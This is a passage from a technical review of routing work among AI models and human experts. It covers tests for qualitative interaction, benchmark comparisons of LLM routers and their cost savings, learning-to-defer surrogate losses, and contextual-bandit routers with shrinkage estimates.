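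*Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) provides code for the calculation. With two groups, the smaller sum must exceed 2.71 for significance at the 5% level, so each agent must lead in one group by at least 1.65 standard errors. With four groups, the cut-off rises to 5.43.

Suppose the hospital's two readers both read the same trial scans, 70% of them common, and make their errors independently within each kind. If their measured accuracies match the true ones, the test gives these results:

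| Scans in the trial | (D/s)² on common scans | (D/s)² on rare scans | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.007 |

With 50 scans, the hospital couldn't confirm that the human is better on rare ones, even though the true difference is 20 points. With 200, it would still miss the reversal about 30% of the time, because measured accuracies vary from trial to trial.

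An ordinary interaction test checks only whether D differs between groups, not whether its sign reverses. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery. Among men, 69% of cooled patients and 57% of uncooled patients recovered well. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The effect differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.03), but the test for a reversal was not significant (p > 0.2), because the two-point difference among women could easily be due to chance.

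An operator who must give each agent a fixed share of the tasks needs only the ordinary test for variation in Δ(x), because any variation allows a gain. If the agents charge different fees, the operator needs to test for reversals around the difference in fees, where Δ(x) is above that difference for some inputs and below it for others. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) defines reversals around any chosen threshold.

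Failing to detect a reversal is weak evidence that one agent is better on every kind of input. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) considers a trial with ten equal groups that is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If two of the groups have an effect of the same size as the average but in the opposite direction, Gail and Simon's test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the reversal. Similarly, if the agent that is worse overall has a narrow speciality, a test set large enough to establish which agent is better overall may be far too small to reveal that speciality.

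The analyst must also choose the groups before looking at the results. Someone who tries enough ways of dividing the inputs will find one where the weaker agent appears to do better. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore calls for methods that account for this search when the analyst used the data to find the groups. A simpler precaution is to find the groups in one set of results and run the test on another.

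## Evidence from routing between language models

An operator who finds that different models perform best on different kinds of input still has to build a router that sends each input to a suitable model. Language models are convenient for testing routers because researchers can run every model on the same questions once, store the results, and use them to score any number of routers.

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods in this way on five benchmarks. The routers saw only the question and tried to pick a model that would answer it correctly, whatever the cost. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with partial credit on some tasks, and the last two columns are in percentage points:

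| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best method | Nearest-neighbour lookup | Gap between first and fifth method | Best method's distance from oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39 | 80.39 | 0.04 | 11.3 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38 | 68.36 | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51 | 67.16 | 0.52 | 30.5 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12 | 82.08 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85 | 86.78 | 0.21 | 11.1 |

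The top five methods differed by about 0.2 points on average, and none of the differences that Lu and colleagues could test was statistically significant. Nearest-neighbour lookup, one of the simplest methods, came second on average, 0.06 points behind the leader and ahead of much more complex methods. It finds the training questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that got those right most often.

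The gain over the best single model varied far more than the gaps between routers. The oracle beat that model by 11.4 to 37.2 points. These extremes appear to come from RouterBench and EmbedLLM. If so, the best method beat the best single model by only about 0.1 points on RouterBench but by about seven points on EmbedLLM.

### Average strength and individual questions

Lu and colleagues think the routers perform so similarly because they all learn roughly the same thing, which is how strong each model is in general. They learn much less about which model will get a particular question right.

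Across the five benchmarks, hard questions made up 8.5% to 43% of the total but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. A question counted as hard if at most 30% of the models answered it correctly (or at most three models, in the smaller pools). On RouterBench, where 13% of the questions were hard, the routers fell 51.5 points short of the oracle on those questions and only 4.6 points short on the rest.

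Some of this pattern follows from the definition. A router that knows nothing specific about a question will usually pick a model that can't answer it if only two of eleven can, and will rarely do so if ten can. The routers' choices are more informative, because they picked much the same mix of models on hard questions as on all questions, strongly favoring the best model overall, even though the right answers to hard questions came from a much wider range of models.

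Another test takes every pair of models where one answered a question correctly and the other didn't, and counts how often the router ranked the correct one higher. Guessing would score 50%, and the routers did better. Nearest-neighbour lookup scored between 66.5% and 88.7%, depending on the benchmark, and none of the eleven more elaborate, trained routers in this comparison beat it by more than 0.6 points.

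Routers with nearly the same accuracy can make very different choices. Some pairs of routers picked different models on as many as 70% of the questions. Usually the two chosen models were both right or both wrong, so the choice didn't affect the result. In a typical pair, exactly one of the chosen models was right on between 10% and 23% of the questions where the choices differed, and each router picked the right model on about half of these.

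### More training data

A shortage of training data could also explain why the routers stop at the same level. Chen's routers, for instance, had only 480 questions to learn from. Lu and colleagues therefore enlarged the training set of Nine-by-30k about thirteen times, from 23,027 questions to 302,371, and kept the nine models and the test questions the same. They also tried a larger text encoder, the program that turns each question into numbers, and tried adapting the encoder to the routing task. These are the average gains for eight routers:

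| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 |
| Adapted encoder | 0.42 |
| More data | 0.47 |
| More data and adapted encoder | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

More data helped most when the encoder could adapt to it, but even with all three changes the routers averaged 69.4%, about 13 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour lookup also reached 69.4% with more data and the larger encoder, without any adaptation. A shortage of data therefore explains only a small part of the gap to the oracle, at least for this pool and for routers that see only the question. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more information, such as the first part of a model's attempted answer.

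### How often routers beat the best single model

Li and colleagues compared routers directly with the best single model in two separate pools. One pool had 20 small models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other had 13 flagship models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The accuracies are averages over 15 datasets for the small models and ten for the flagships:

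| | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
| Routers that beat it | 4 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best router in both pools was a version of Avengers, which is about as simple as nearest-neighbour lookup. It sorts the training questions into 64 clusters of similar questions and records which model does best in each. It then sends each new question to the model that did best in that question's cluster.

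Avengers gained 3.9 points over the best small model and 2.6 over GPT-5, which is only 17% and 13% of the oracle gap, respectively. But these gains are 77% and 82% of what one would get by using the test results to pick the best model for each dataset. The router therefore did nearly as well as a lookup table that assigns models based only on which dataset a question came from.

Avengers beat GPT-5 on only three of the ten flagship datasets: by 18.5 points on SWE-Bench, a set of repairs to real software, by 9.1 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, and by 6.0 on the open-ended requests of ArenaHard. It did slightly worse on the other seven. GPT-5 solved 16.7% of the SWE-Bench problems in this test, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%, so a router could gain a lot just by recognising software repair tasks.

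SWE-Bench contains only 4% of the questions but supplied about 70% of the total gain, because Li and colleagues weight every dataset equally. An operator whose users rarely ask for software repairs would see less of that gain, and one whose users ask for little else could just use Claude.

Avengers did much worse when the type of question didn't help it choose a model. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models could answer, it picked one of those few models only 25% of the time.

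### A fixed table by task type

If most of the gain comes from recognising the type of task, an operator may not need a trained router. Lee tested this with fourteen models that were current in August 2026. Choosing one model for each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29 questions that routing could improve.

Lee's final table has 21 entries, one for each combination of task type and language. Each entry names the model that was right most often in both runs, with ties going to the cheapest. If an expensive model led by a single question and the lead didn't hold up in both runs, Lee usually chose a cheaper model. These substitutions lowered the table's score from 268 to 262 out of 294. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, scored 245 and cost $7.69 per run, compared with $3.33 for the table.

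Variation between runs alone is unlikely to explain the lead of 17 questions, which is 5.8% of the total. Although 5.4% of individual scores changed between the two runs, the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled, so no model's total moved by more than nine questions.

The lack of held-out questions is a more serious problem. Suppose fourteen models were equally good, each with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and made their mistakes independently. On 294 questions, the luckiest would score about 247. Picking the best performer on each of seven task types would appear to raise the score to about 264, a gain of 17 questions from luck alone. Real models miss many of the same questions, so luck must have contributed less to Lee's result, but only a test on new questions could show how much less.

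Even an accurate score might not apply to other work of the same type, because the questions for each type came from a single source. The coding questions, for example, are all programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and the best model for these may not be the best for fixing a company's website.

Despite these doubts, Lee's results support the same conclusion as those of Li and colleagues. Coarse categories seem to be enough when the work falls into clearly different types, different models have large leads on some of them, and the operator has enough results for each type to distinguish a real lead from chance. Under those conditions a table is easy to build and check, and a trained router should have to beat it on new questions before anyone takes on the work of maintaining one.

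Choosing a model by task category helps little when nearly all the tasks are of one type. Seven of the eight questions that Lee's choice by task type failed to recover were coding questions. Trained routers don't yet solve this problem, as Shihab and colleagues' audit also suggested. In Lu and colleagues' results, the best router was 6.5 points below the oracle on mathematics questions alone and 15.6 points below on reading comprehension and question answering.

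### Choosing after the models have answered

Perhaps the question alone provides too little information, and a system that could see every model's answer would choose better. Zhang and Yao (2026) tried such a system in *OrchSLM*, using seven small models that each answered every question 20 times. Their system favours answers that the models give often and can give more weight to the more accurate models. This is a form of combination, and it takes a lot of computation because the system needs 140 answers to produce one.

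A routing system for seven language models was compared with a simpler rule that uses the answer of whichever model repeats itself most consistently. As the models disagreed more, the system corrected more of the rule's mistakes but also replaced more of its right answers with wrong ones. The net benefit was largest at moderate disagreement. When the models disagree strongly, one of them may well be right, but the wrong answers together also have more support.

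The same trade-off appears in the comparison with the best single model. Each question counts ten times here, because Zhang and Yao repeated the test with different samples of answers:

| Test | Answers scored | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 1,980 | 155 | 93 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 5,000 | 280 | 158 | 2.4 |
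| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13,190 | 230 | 128 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 9 | 2 | 0.1 |

On the first three tests, the system lost more than one right answer for every two mistakes it corrected. The gains are also somewhat overstated, because Zhang and Yao tuned the system on the same questions they used to score it. When they chose the settings on some questions and scored them on others, the results ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.2.

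As models were added to the pool, the oracle's accuracy kept rising, but the system's accuracy usually peaked with three or four models. On GPQA, at least one of the seven models favoured the right answer 78.5% of the time, but the system chose it only 43.3% of the time. Seeing the answers therefore helps less than one might expect, at least with small models, which often repeat the same wrong answer.

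### Saving money

A router can save money without improving accuracy. It can do this by sending inputs to a cheaper model that does just as well on them, even if the expensive model is never worse. It can be more accurate than the best single model only if it sends some inputs to another model that does better on them.

Li and colleagues recorded what each flagship router spent:

| | Average accuracy | Cost relative to GPT-5 |
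|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | 100% |
| Avengers-Pro, ignoring cost | 68.6% | 106% |
| Avengers-Pro, a cheaper setting | 66.2% | 70% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | 89% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | 47% |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | 6% |

Avengers-Pro, the version of Avengers for this pool, could raise accuracy by 2.6 points at about the same cost as GPT-5, or match GPT-5's accuracy for about 30% less. It couldn't do both at once, because the two results came from different settings of the router.

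RouteLLM achieved both on a smaller scale, using only GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B. It cost much less than GPT-5 on SimpleQA, where Qwen3-235B is both cheaper and more accurate.

FrugalGPT and HybridLLM used the same two models and saved more money, but lost considerable accuracy. An operator can always save money by sending some questions to the cheaper model at random, so a router that loses accuracy to save money should at least beat a random split with the same cost. A random split that cost as much as FrugalGPT would have averaged about 60.2%, slightly better than FrugalGPT. One that cost as much as HybridLLM would have averaged about 56.8%, slightly worse than HybridLLM.

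OpenRouter's automatic router, a commercial service, did much worse. Li and colleagues tested it on nine of the ten datasets, leaving out the one that requires tools. It averaged 49.7%, while GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, averaged 65.6%. Using the router cost 23% less than using GPT-5 but lost 16 points of accuracy. Qwen3-235B, which the router couldn't choose, averaged 57.6% on its own at less than 4% of the router's cost. The test covers one version of the service, with the models it offered in December 2025, and most of the questions are harder than everyday requests. Still, it shows that a router can save money while choosing models poorly.

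Lee's savings are easier to trust than the gain in accuracy, because even the table's more expensive run cost $3.60, about half the $7.07 of Claude Opus 5's cheaper run. Most of the table's cost came from a single entry, which sent Korean coding questions to the expensive Claude Fable 5. Sending all coding questions to Grok 4.3 instead would have cut the cost to $0.51 and lowered the score by three questions, to 259. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so there is little evidence that the adopted table is worth six times the cost.

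An operator could probably have saved most of the money without a table, by switching to Gemini 3.7 Flash for everything. It answered 244 questions correctly, one fewer than Claude Opus 5, and its listed price per token was 15% of Claude Opus 5's, although the bill also depends on how many tokens each model uses. The fair baseline for a claim about savings is therefore the cheapest single model that is accurate enough, which may not be the most accurate one.

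## Learning each agent's strengths from feedback

A hospital can't ask every radiologist to read every scan, the way researchers can run every language model on every test question, so it has to estimate conditional accuracy from fewer results. It can do this *offline*, by training a fixed rule on past cases with known outcomes and expert judgments, or *online*, by assigning real cases from the start and updating its estimates as the outcomes arrive.

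### The loss behind learning to defer

Most offline work on people and classifiers uses learning to defer. The system has a classifier, which predicts a class h(x), and a *rejector*, r(x), which is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the classifier keeps it. Let y be the true class and m the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from the 0-1 loss

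L(h, r) = E[1{h(x) ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 1}],

where 1{ } equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The loss is simply the error rate of the whole system.

The best a classifier can do is to predict the likeliest class, which is right with probability max P(y | x). The expert is right with probability μ₂(x) = P(m = y | x). The loss is therefore lowest if the system defers whenever

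μ₂(x) ≥ max P(y | x).

This is the earlier rule for two agents, with the best possible classifier as agent 1. The expert can still outperform that classifier by using information that isn't in x, such as the patient's history.

A neural network can't learn this rule by minimising the 0-1 loss directly. Training lowers the loss through many tiny changes to the network, but a tiny change usually leaves the number of errors the same, so the 0-1 loss gives no direction for the next change. Designers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

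Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating deferral as one more class. With K classes, the network produces K + 1 scores, one for each class and one, g_⊥, for deferring. The standard softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ(x) = exp(gᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(x)).

The loss on one training case is then

−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} log p_⊥(x).

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier and rewards a high score for the true class. The second rewards a high score for deferring, but only if the expert was right. Averaged over all cases with the same x, the loss is

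−Σ P(y | x) log p_y(x) − μ₂(x) log p_⊥(x),

where the sum runs over the classes. An expression like this is smallest when each p is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The class weights add up to 1 and the deferral weight is μ₂(x), so at the minimum

p_y(x) = P(y | x)/(1 + μ₂(x)) and p_⊥(x) = μ₂(x)/(1 + μ₂(x)).

Because all the options have the same denominator, deferring has the highest score exactly when μ₂(x) is at least as large as the top class probability, which is the optimal rule.

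In the hospital, suppose the likelier class has a probability of 0.95 on every common scan and 0.60 on every rare one. The minimum is then:

| | Likelier class | Other class | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scans | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Rare scans | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The system keeps the common scans and sends the rare ones to the human. Statisticians call a surrogate loss *consistent* if minimizing it also minimizes the system's actual error. This guarantee holds only with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, and some losses don't offer it even then. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two classes and proved that the extended version wasn't consistent. A system trained with it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, never deferred to the expert. The classifier's loss on the training images fell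 towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring always looked worse.

### Training the classifier for the cases it keeps

Raghu and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a classifier as usual, trained a second model to predict the expert's errors, and compared the two to decide who should handle each case. With unlimited data and flexible models, this method also gives the optimal rule. But a classifier with limited capacity may use it on cases the expert will handle anyway, as Okati and colleagues also argued.

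Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of inputs and an expert who is always right on the larger group. The classifier can only draw a straight line between the classes. A line fitted to all the inputs separates the classes badly in both groups, but a line fitted only to the smaller group works well there. The best system therefore trains the classifier only on the smaller group and defers every input in the larger group to the expert.

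Their loss has an optional weight, here called a, that multiplies the first term whenever the expert was right. At a = 1 the loss is unchanged, and at a = 0 the classifier learns only from cases the expert got wrong. In 200 random simulations of a two-group problem, a = 0 beat separate training by 6.4 points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). Values of 0.5 and 1 did no better than separate training.

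Lowering a makes the loss inconsistent. On the hospital's common scans, a = 0 gives deferral a weight of 0.85 and leaves 0.15 for the two classes together. The system would defer all of these scans, although the classifier is more accurate on them, and all of the rare ones too. Its accuracy would be 0.835, the same as the human's, instead of 0.905. A designer therefore has to choose the value of a by testing several on held-out cases.

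On real data, the advantage of joint training was smaller. Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who knew some of the CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, and joint training beat separate training by about one point on average. With only 2,000 training images, joint training scored 70.1% and separate training 62.3%, a much larger difference that they attribute to training one network instead of two. On tweets that might contain hate speech, the two methods scored 92.9% and 92.4%, which they call similar.

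An accurate expert also makes the problem harder in one respect, because the system has fewer mistakes to learn from. If an expert is right on 95% of 10,000 cases, the system has only about 500 mistakes that show where that expert is weak. Mozannar and Sontag derive a limit on how far a trained system can fall short of the best one, and that limit depends partly on how many mistakes the expert makes in the training data.

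### Several experts

With several experts, the system should compare the classifier's top class probability with the highest μⱼ(x) among the experts. The obvious extension of the loss adds a deferral score for each expert and a reward for each expert who was right. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* derives a family of losses for this setting that includes Mozannar and Sontag's as the special case with one expert and a logistic loss.

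Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that the obvious extension to several experts gives some cases too much influence in training. If six of eight experts are right on a case, that case has seven times its usual influence. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on those where the choice of agent matters least. Adding copies of an existing expert makes this worse, although the copies don't change the best assignment. Another method rewards only the correct expert who already has the highest score. That removes the extra influence but lowers the scores of the other correct experts, which can keep a narrow specialist from being assigned cases.

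Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate output, uⱼ(x), which estimates that expert's chance of being right. With J experts, the loss is

−log p_y(x) − (λ/J) Σⱼ [tⱼ log uⱼ(x) + (1 − tⱼ) log(1 − uⱼ(x))],

where tⱼ is 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much weight the experts get relative to the classifier. The softmax now covers only the classes, so experts no longer compete with the classes or with each other for a total of one. The system defers if the largest uⱼ(x) exceeds the largest p_y(x).

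A test on CIFAR-10 used 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts whose skills overlapped heavily. The system scored about 91.9% with each number of experts, compared with about 91% for a classifier that never deferred. The five older methods all did worse than that classifier, and one fell from 86.0% with eight experts to 78.3% with 32.

Even the new method had trouble on a dataset of forest types, where it could defer to five expert models. The system scored 93.4%, compared with 92.9% for a separately trained classifier, but the classifier inside the system scored 94.1%. If the 94.1% covers all inputs, as the other results suggest, the system would have done better by never deferring.

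### When expert judgments are scarce

Datasets usually record the true class of every case but an expert's opinion on few or none. Mozannar and Sontag tried to work around this on CIFAR-10, where they had annotators' labels for 5,000 images and only the true classes for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a typical annotator errs, applied it to the 50,000, and trained the deferral system on both sets.

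The system reached 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separate training. The simulated annotator alone averaged 95.2%, so separate training gained nothing over giving every image to the annotator, while the system gained about one point.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reports the opposite ranking when expert labels are scarce, with separate training doing better than joint training even when the joint method also filled in missing labels. This is probably because a separately trained classifier can use every case with a known class, while plain joint training uses only those that an expert has judged. Separate training had no such advantage in Mozannar and Sontag's test with 2,000 images because every image had an expert label. A designer with many cases of known class but few expert labels has good reason to try both methods.

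Other methods need only a small sample of each expert's work. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) summarise each expert from a few examples and use the summary to generate artificial labels for training. On three datasets, systems trained on these labels soon came close to the best achievable result. Keswani and colleagues also allow for experts who have judged only some of the training cases.

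### Learning from one agent's answer at a time

An online router starts without these records. It gets a result only for the agent it chose, so it has no evidence of whether another agent would have done better on the same case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that deployed deferral systems have the same limitation, because the expert answers only the cases the system defers. A hospital could cheaply run its classifier on every scan, but it would still lack the human's results for most of them.

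Learning each agent's strengths from feedback is a *contextual bandit* problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Each assignment gets a task done and provides information about the chosen agent, but these two aims can conflict. The agent that looks best now is the best choice for the current task, but trying another might improve later choices.

Wu and colleagues fit a separate model of μₐ(x) for each agent and update it only with that agent's results. They tried two kinds of model. The logistic model is

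μₐ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−θₐ·x)),

where θₐ is a list of weights, one for each feature of the context. All weights start at zero, so every agent starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.5. After each answer, the weights move in proportion to the difference between the result (1 or 0) and the predicted chance of success. If the context is a single number, this model can only rise or fall steadily along it, so it can't represent an agent that is best in the middle.

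The tree model averages 20 small decision trees. Each tree divides the contexts into at most eight groups, with at least ten results in each, and predicts the agent's success rate for each group. The router refits the trees after every 20 new results from an agent, using a different random sample of that agent's record for each tree.

The router then uses its estimates to choose an agent. *Greedy* choice always uses the current best estimate, while *Thompson sampling* explores by using a random but plausible one. For the logistic model, the router draws the weights at random from the range that the data support, and for the tree model it picks one of the 20 trees at random. These draws vary widely for an agent with few results, so that agent sometimes gets the highest estimate and receives the task. As results accumulate, the draws vary less and the router explores less.

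### Why greedy choice can be enough

Greedy choice can fail badly without exploration. Suppose the hospital's router tracks each reader's success rate on each kind of scan and tries each reader once on a rare scan. The chance that the classifier gets its scan right and the human gets theirs wrong is 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%. The human's recorded success rate is then zero, while the classifier's stays above zero because it has one success, so the router never gives the human another rare scan. It loses the whole six-point gain and never receives the evidence that would correct the human's success rate.

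Fixed workload shares make this less likely. If the human must read half of all scans, the penalty from the router's running counters keeps sending work to the human, so the router keeps receiving the human's results. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why greedy choice and Thompson sampling performed about equally well in their experiments.

But the shares only guarantee that the human reads some scans, and those could all be common ones. In the unlucky hospital, with even shares, a penalty constant of 0.5 and counters at zero, the classifier would read three rare scans in a row before its penalty grew large enough to send a fourth to the human. Runs of four rare scans are frequent enough in a stream of thousands, but with a constant of 0.05, the run would have to be more than 20 scans long, which would practically never happen. A small constant gives the router fewer chances to correct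 a bad estimate.

A model that links contexts can make up for this, because the human's results on some scans then inform the estimate for others. Research on greedy bandits without workload shares also suggests that deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, 2017) proves that with two agents and sufficiently varied contexts, greedy choice loses accuracy no faster, in the long run, than the best methods do. Because the contexts vary, each agent sometimes looks best and so gets tried. The paper also proposes an algorithm that starts greedy and explores only if the results suggest that it must.

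*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens this kind of result for models in which success depends linearly on the context. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes the limits of greedy choice, which seems to need both varied contexts and a model with a fixed formula. It fails in almost every case if the only assumption is that similar contexts have similar results. Wu and colleagues' logistic model is closer to what greedy choice needs than a table of separate success rates is. They didn't repeat their comparison of greedy choice and Thompson sampling without workload shares, so it is uncertain how much the shares contributed.

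### Eight experiments against a random split

Wu and colleagues tested four routers on eight datasets, one router for each combination of model and way of choosing. Each main test had two agents, and the first agent's share of the tasks ranged from 20% to 80%. They ran every test with 100 random orderings of the tasks and compared the routers' error rates with those of a random split with the same shares.

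A router that learned both agents' overall accuracies perfectly but ignored the context would do no better in the long run than the random split. Its choices would be unrelated to the inputs, so each agent would get a typical mix of tasks and be right at its overall rate, and the fixed shares would then determine the combined accuracy. Any lasting gain over the random split must therefore come from using the context.

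These are the results for six of the datasets. The last column gives the range over the four routers and five different shares:

| Dataset | Tasks | Agents' accuracies | Random even split | Fall in error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (term deposits) | 12,357 | 0.91 and 0.53 | 0.72 | 4.8 to 10.7 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 3,624 | 0.72 and 0.57 | 0.645 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| MMLU (two exam subjects) | 217 | 0.32 and 0.47 | 0.395 | 2.5 to 6.2 |
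| ImageNet16H (noisy images) | 2,000 | 0.77 and 0.86 | 0.815 | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 2,000 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.3 to 8.0 |
| Civil (toxic comments) | 5,880 | 0.58 and 0.56 | 0.57 | 4.1 to 6.7 |

The other two datasets, Credit and Cardio, have identical entries in the published summary, including the standard error. One is probably a copying mistake, so neither is reliable. In a separate test with even shares and five pairs of agents, the greedy tree router cut errors by 0.6 to 3.4 points on Credit and by 2.5 to 6.4 points on Cardio.

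Every router beat the random split on every dataset, but not always the better agent. Error fell most on Bank, where a router raised accuracy by 10.7 points, from 72% with a random even split to about 83%. The better agent alone would score 91% there, but the even split required giving half the work to an agent that was right 53% of the time. With even shares, the routers also fell short of the better agent on Coupon and MMLU, and at best roughly matched it on ImageNet16H. Every router beat both agents at every share only on Camelyon17 and Civil.

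The size of the gain on Bank also depended on which features each agent happened to receive. Wu and colleagues gave one agent a random selection of at most a fifth of the features and the other agent the rest. Over five such divisions, with even shares, the greedy tree router gained between 1.5 and 2.7 points in three cases, and 8.0 and 10.7 points in the other two, when one agent was very weak. When they varied the division more widely, the gain was positive in all 100 tests but sometimes as small as 0.2 points.

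Some of the pairs were also likely to show a gain, because the better of the two language models on Civil depended on the demographic group, and the exam subjects were ones on which different models led. The results therefore show that a router can learn such strengths from limited feedback, but they are little evidence of how often such strengths occur. The 100 orderings also reuse the same tasks and agents, so the small standard errors don't include the uncertainty from having only 217 exam questions and 200 ImageNet16H images, each of which appears ten times.

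Camelyon17 is the most informative test because both agents had an error rate of 31%, so a random split did as well as the best fixed agent. The agents were simple classifiers, each trained on tissue images from a different hospital, and both classified images from a third. The context was a single number summarising the colours and brightness of each image. When the agents received equal shares of the images, the routers' error averaged about 23%, about eight points below either baseline.

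Wu and colleagues also estimated how low the error could go using the context if the router didn't have to learn as it went. They fitted the models to all the test results at once, then assigned the same tasks again with no workload limits, which gave an error of 16%. The online routers reduced the error by about eight of a possible 15 points, and Wu and colleagues attribute the other seven to the need to learn while routing. Workload limits explain little of the difference, since the rule without limits also gave each agent about half the tasks. But the need to learn probably accounts for less than the full seven points. The 16% is optimistic because the models were scored on the same results they were fitted to, and the penalty constant of 0.5 also reduces accuracy somewhat even when the estimates are good.

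### When overall accuracy is the safer guide

A router that has learned too little can do worse than one that ignores the context. If an agent's true accuracy in some group of inputs is p, an estimate from n results has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the inputs more finely makes n smaller in every group. Suppose both of the hospital's readers read 100 trial scans, and the hospital then sends each group of scans to whoever did better on it, tossing a coin for ties. If each group contains only common or only rare scans and the readers' errors are independent, the expected gain over the classifier is:

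| Groups | Trial scans in each | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (common and rare) | 70 and 30 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005 |

The finer divisions add noise but no information about who is better. Accuracy falls further when one agent is better in every group. If the classifier were right on 85% of the scans in each group and the human on 65%, using 100 groups would send 40% of scans to the human and lower accuracy by eight points. Comparing overall accuracy on the same 100 scans would almost certainly show that the classifier is better.

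This risk is hard to justify in rare contexts. In a stream of 5,000 tasks, a context that makes up 1% of them yields 50 results, or 25 for each of two agents. If both are right about 80% of the time, the standard error of the gap between them is 11 points, so the router can't reliably detect a true gap of ten. Even if it could, choosing the better agent in that context would add only 0.1 points to overall accuracy.

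With more agents, there are fewer results for each, and it is more likely that one will look good by luck. If ten agents are all right 80% of the time in some context and each has 25 results there, the luckiest will appear to be right about 92% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' theoretical bound for logistic models with Thompson sampling, the loss per task from learning rises in proportion to the number of agents and falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so twice as many agents need about four times as many tasks to keep that loss the same. More agents can still help if they differ enough. Contextual routers also beat a random split with three and five language models, and Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan, in *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification*, found that learning which tasks suit which online workers can give more accurate labels at lower cost when the workers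 are diverse.

A router doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of estimate. It can *shrink* each agent's estimate for a group towards that agent's overall accuracy:

estimate = (t + wμ̂)/(n + w),

where the agent was right on t of n tasks in the group, μ̂ is the agent's measured overall accuracy, and w is the number of results that the overall figure counts for. With no results in the group, the estimate is just μ̂. As n grows, the group's own results take over.

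*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula to estimate a doctor's accuracy on each class of medical image from a small sample of past answers. By default, a doctor who was right on t of n cases in a class gets an estimate of (t + 1)/(n + 2), so two out of two gives 0.75 instead of 1. This default pulls estimates towards 0.5, but a designer who already knows something about the doctor can start from a better figure. Strong and colleagues report that this knowledge raises accuracy when there are few or no past answers.

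Shrinking towards overall accuracy makes the agent with the higher overall accuracy the default. If two agents have the same n and w, the one with the lower overall accuracy gets a group only if it has at least w(μ̂₁ − μ̂₂) more right answers there. With overall accuracies of 0.85 and 0.65 and w = 10, that is two more. In the example with one trial scan per group, the human can't get two more right than the classifier, so the classifier gets every scan and the eight-point loss disappears. When the overall accuracies are only a point apart, as in the original hospital, the same w does little more than break ties. A wrong choice reduces accuracy less on average there, but overall accuracy is also less useful to the router.

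The best w depends on v, the variance of an agent's true accuracy across groups. Under a standard statistical model, w = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1. In the hospital, this is about 4 for the classifier, whose accuracy ranges from 0.95 to 0.60, and about 260 for the human, whose accuracy ranges only from 0.85 to 0.80. A few results on rare scans should therefore change the router's estimate of the classifier's accuracy on those scans, but the router would need hundreds of results before moving its estimate for the human far from the human's overall accuracy.

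## Evidence from dividing work between people and classifiers

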